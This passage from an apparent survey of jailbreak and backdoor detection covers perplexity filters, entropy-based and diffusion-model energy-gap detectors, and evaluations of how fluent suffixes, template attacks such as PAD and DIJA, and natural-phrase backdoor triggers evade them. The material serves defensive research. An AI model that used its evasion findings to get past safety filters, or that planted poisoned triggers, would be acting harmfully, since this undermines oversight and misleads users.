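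That advantage soon shrank. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes a test in which the attacker only has to make a model write the word "purple". Perplexity perfectly separated ordinary suffix attacks from natural prompts, but suffixes optimised against a perplexity filter had perplexities well below those of natural prompts. Getting a model to write "purple" is probably easier than getting a detailed harmful answer, which may be why the optimisation worked. A filter that also flagged very low perplexity might have caught these suffixes, at least until the attacker optimised for perplexities typical of natural prompts.

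### Attacks that read like ordinary text

Later attacks often build fluency into the search for a suffix. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint on attacks because perplexity filters are so well established. It also notes that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable, so a threshold chosen for GPT-2 may be useless for another model.

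Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested five kinds of optimised suffix on six models. They chose ordinary prompts with perplexities that matched those of the fluent attacks. Their matching held the AUROC of whole-prompt perplexity to 46% to 51%, so this result doesn't measure how well a filter would work on everyday traffic. The best windowed perplexity for each model still reached 77% to 91%, so even fluent suffixes had unusual stretches.

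Their own detector looks for a lasting change within the prompt. It measures the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each position. The baseline comes from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer puts before every user message. The detector then keeps a running total:

W(t) = max( 0, W(t−1) + Z(t) )

Z(t) is how far the entropy at token *t* lies above the baseline's median, in units of the baseline's normal spread. Twenty tokens that are each one unit above the median add 20 to the total, W, while an isolated spike of 5 units adds only 5. The detector raises an alarm when W passes a threshold.

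The AUROC was 82% to 91%, which was higher than the best windowed perplexity on four models, equal on one and lower on one. Most of the gain came from the running total, not from entropy. On LLaMA-2-7B, a running total of negative log-likelihoods had an AUROC of 92%, compared with 88% for entropy. Averaging likelihood over the prompt therefore loses some of the evidence of these attacks.

About a fifth of the detector's alarms on that model were false, even though half of the prompts were attacks. If attacks were rare, most alarms would be false, although everyday prompts may be easier to classify than the matched ones. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using the detector to decide which prompts a slower safety model should check. They acknowledge that an attacker could try to design suffixes that keep the entropy steady.

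Jailbreaks written as ordinary requests may have no suffix. They might use a role-play or a hypothetical scenario, so the harmful intent is in the meaning of the whole text. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 such prompts, mostly from public sources, on six models. A perplexity filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. Of the 3,000 combinations of prompt, model and threshold, 346 were successful jailbreaks, about nine in ten of them on two of the models.

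The attacks' perplexities were at or below the normal range, so lowering the threshold would have flagged most ordinary prompts before the attacks. The filter caught none of the attacks partly because Pratap and colleagues define them as fluent text with ordinary perplexity. But anyone can find such prompts online, and their writers didn't need to know about the filter to evade it.

The same limits apply to text that a model retrieves rather than receives from its user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concerns instructions hidden in material such as emails. It recommends perplexity filters only against attacks that people can't read, and warns that these filters can falsely flag code, web addresses and mathematics.

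*"Someone Hid It"*

*Someone Hid It* (2026) describes an attack on systems that search a document collection for a language model. The attack raised the perplexity of every document it altered, but the paper reports that none exceeded the highest perplexity in the original collection of about 50,000 documents, and most ranked below the top 100 by perplexity. A defender who still had the original document could detect the increase, but perplexity gives a filter little evidence of tampering when only the altered document is available.

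### Energy in diffusion language models

Most language models write one token after another. A masked diffusion language model starts with a response made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps, predicting all the remaining blanks at each step. A defender can therefore watch the predictions change before the response is complete.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, define an energy gap for this process:

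energy gap = Σ log( probability of refusal tokens / probability of compliance tokens )

The sum runs over the remaining blanks. Refusal tokens include "sorry" and "cannot", and compliance tokens include "sure" and "here". If a blank has a 6% probability of a refusal token and 2% of a compliance token, it contributes log 3, or 1.1. At 1% and 4%, it contributes −1.4. A positive total means the response is heading for a refusal. Like perplexity, the gap does not depend on the overall size of the logits.

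The simplest detector divides the probability of refusal by the probability of compliance before the model fills in any blanks, and treats a high ratio as a sign of a harmful request. Its AUROC was above 85% for plain harmful requests on all three main models. Template attacks evade it by placing text among the blanks. The PAD attack inserts structural phrases, and the DIJA attack inserts harmful text. The AUROC for these attacks was below 50% on every model, and sometimes far below, because the templates made refusal look less likely than it does for harmless prompts.

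Two further scores track what happens next. The logit slope measures how quickly the logits move away from their starting values during the first half of the process. The gap slope measures how quickly the energy gap falls during the first quarter. On LLaDA-8B and LLaDA-1.5, the logit slope had an AUROC of 84% to 91% against the two template attacks and a third attack that overwrites the model's predictions partway through. The third model, Dream-7B, gave a mixed result:

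| Model | Attack | AUROC, starting ratio | AUROC, logit slope | AUROC, gap slope | Caught by all three at about 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | PAD | 45% | 90% | 39% | 14% |
| LLaDA-8B | DIJA | 17% | 89% | 28% | 8% |
| Dream-7B | PAD | 39% | 52% | 98% | 85% |
| Dream-7B | DIJA | 11% | 92% | 76% | 56% |

The logit slope was close to chance against PAD on Dream-7B, where the gap slope worked almost perfectly. On LLaDA-8B, high AUROCs still led to very few detections because the scores of the most extreme harmless prompts overlapped with those of the attacks. The combined detector also splits its false alarm allowance among three scores, only one of which is useful against these attacks on that model.

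Bach and colleagues prove that moving the energy gap from clearly positive to clearly negative requires a minimum amount of "kinetic energy", a measure of how quickly the predicted probabilities change. Doubling the distance the gap moves quadruples this minimum. This supports looking at how quickly the probabilities change, but it doesn't guarantee detection, since they can also change rapidly in harmless answers.

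In a further test on LLaDA-8B, PAD was weakened until the detectors missed it, but the model then produced only fragments instead of harmful answers. That test varied one setting of a known attack. Nobody has yet optimised an attack against these scores, the kind of test that defeated the image detectors.

### Reused suffixes and learned phrases

An attacker can optimise one suffix over many requests and several models, then add it to new requests. This suffix is the text equivalent of a universal perturbation. Early suffixes had high perplexity because the attacker has to use whatever tokens work. A defender who has seen a reused suffix once can also block that exact string.

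A backdoor attacker first chooses a trigger phrase, then trains the model to respond to it, so the phrase can be ordinary text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes some triggers that are meaningless pairs of letters, which perplexity might expose, and others that are common words such as "completely". Blocking a common word would also block many harmless prompts.

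The model's output can still reveal such a trigger. Lyu found that backdoored text classifiers gave the correct label an unusually low log-probability when the trigger was present, and built a detector that tries many candidate words and looks for this pattern. The detector examines models, not individual prompts. It uses log-probabilities, so the result doesn't show whether the energy score would work.

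### Natural triggers and stealth ratings

A language model can now write the triggers and the poisoned examples itself. In Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*

In one backdoor attack, an AI agent proposes a phrase that suits a topic, writes training examples containing it, and fine-tunes the target model on them. In one scenario, the phrase "fast food" makes the model recommend a particular restaurant chain. An ordinary user might type those words without knowing about the backdoor. No prompt filter can detect the attack in that case, because nobody has altered the prompt.

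With 200 poisoned examples, attacks using natural phrases as triggers succeeded 94% to 96% of the time on three open models, only slightly less often than attacks using a fixed, conspicuous trigger (95% to 100%). With only ten poisoned examples, the natural phrases worked 31% to 61% of the time.

A language model also rated the stealth of each method. The automatically written triggers scored 5.00 in all twelve combinations of model and number of examples, while the other methods scored between 2.00 and 3.70. This is reasonable evidence that the new examples read more naturally to a language model than the older ones.

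The rating is weaker evidence of stealth in general. Before training, a reviewing agent had already checked whether each trigger was natural and unobtrusive, and the method kept only the examples that passed. The reviewer could be the same agent that wrote them. A similar judge would therefore almost certainly rate these examples highly. The comparison also has no score for clean examples, so it doesn't show whether the judge could tell them from examples with triggers.

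*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes that baseline in a test of a different attack, which uses a preamble to change a model's answers. Sixteen people who knew about the possible attacks marked 14% of the attacked answers and 12% of the clean ones as attacked, so they could barely distinguish the two groups. A high rating for the attacked texts alone could not have shown this.

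Rating examples one at a time also misses patterns across the training set. At the highest poisoning rate Li and colleagues tested, a fifth of the examples were poisoned. Each poisoned example could look natural on its own, even though a simple count would show how often the same phrase appeared with the same recommendation.
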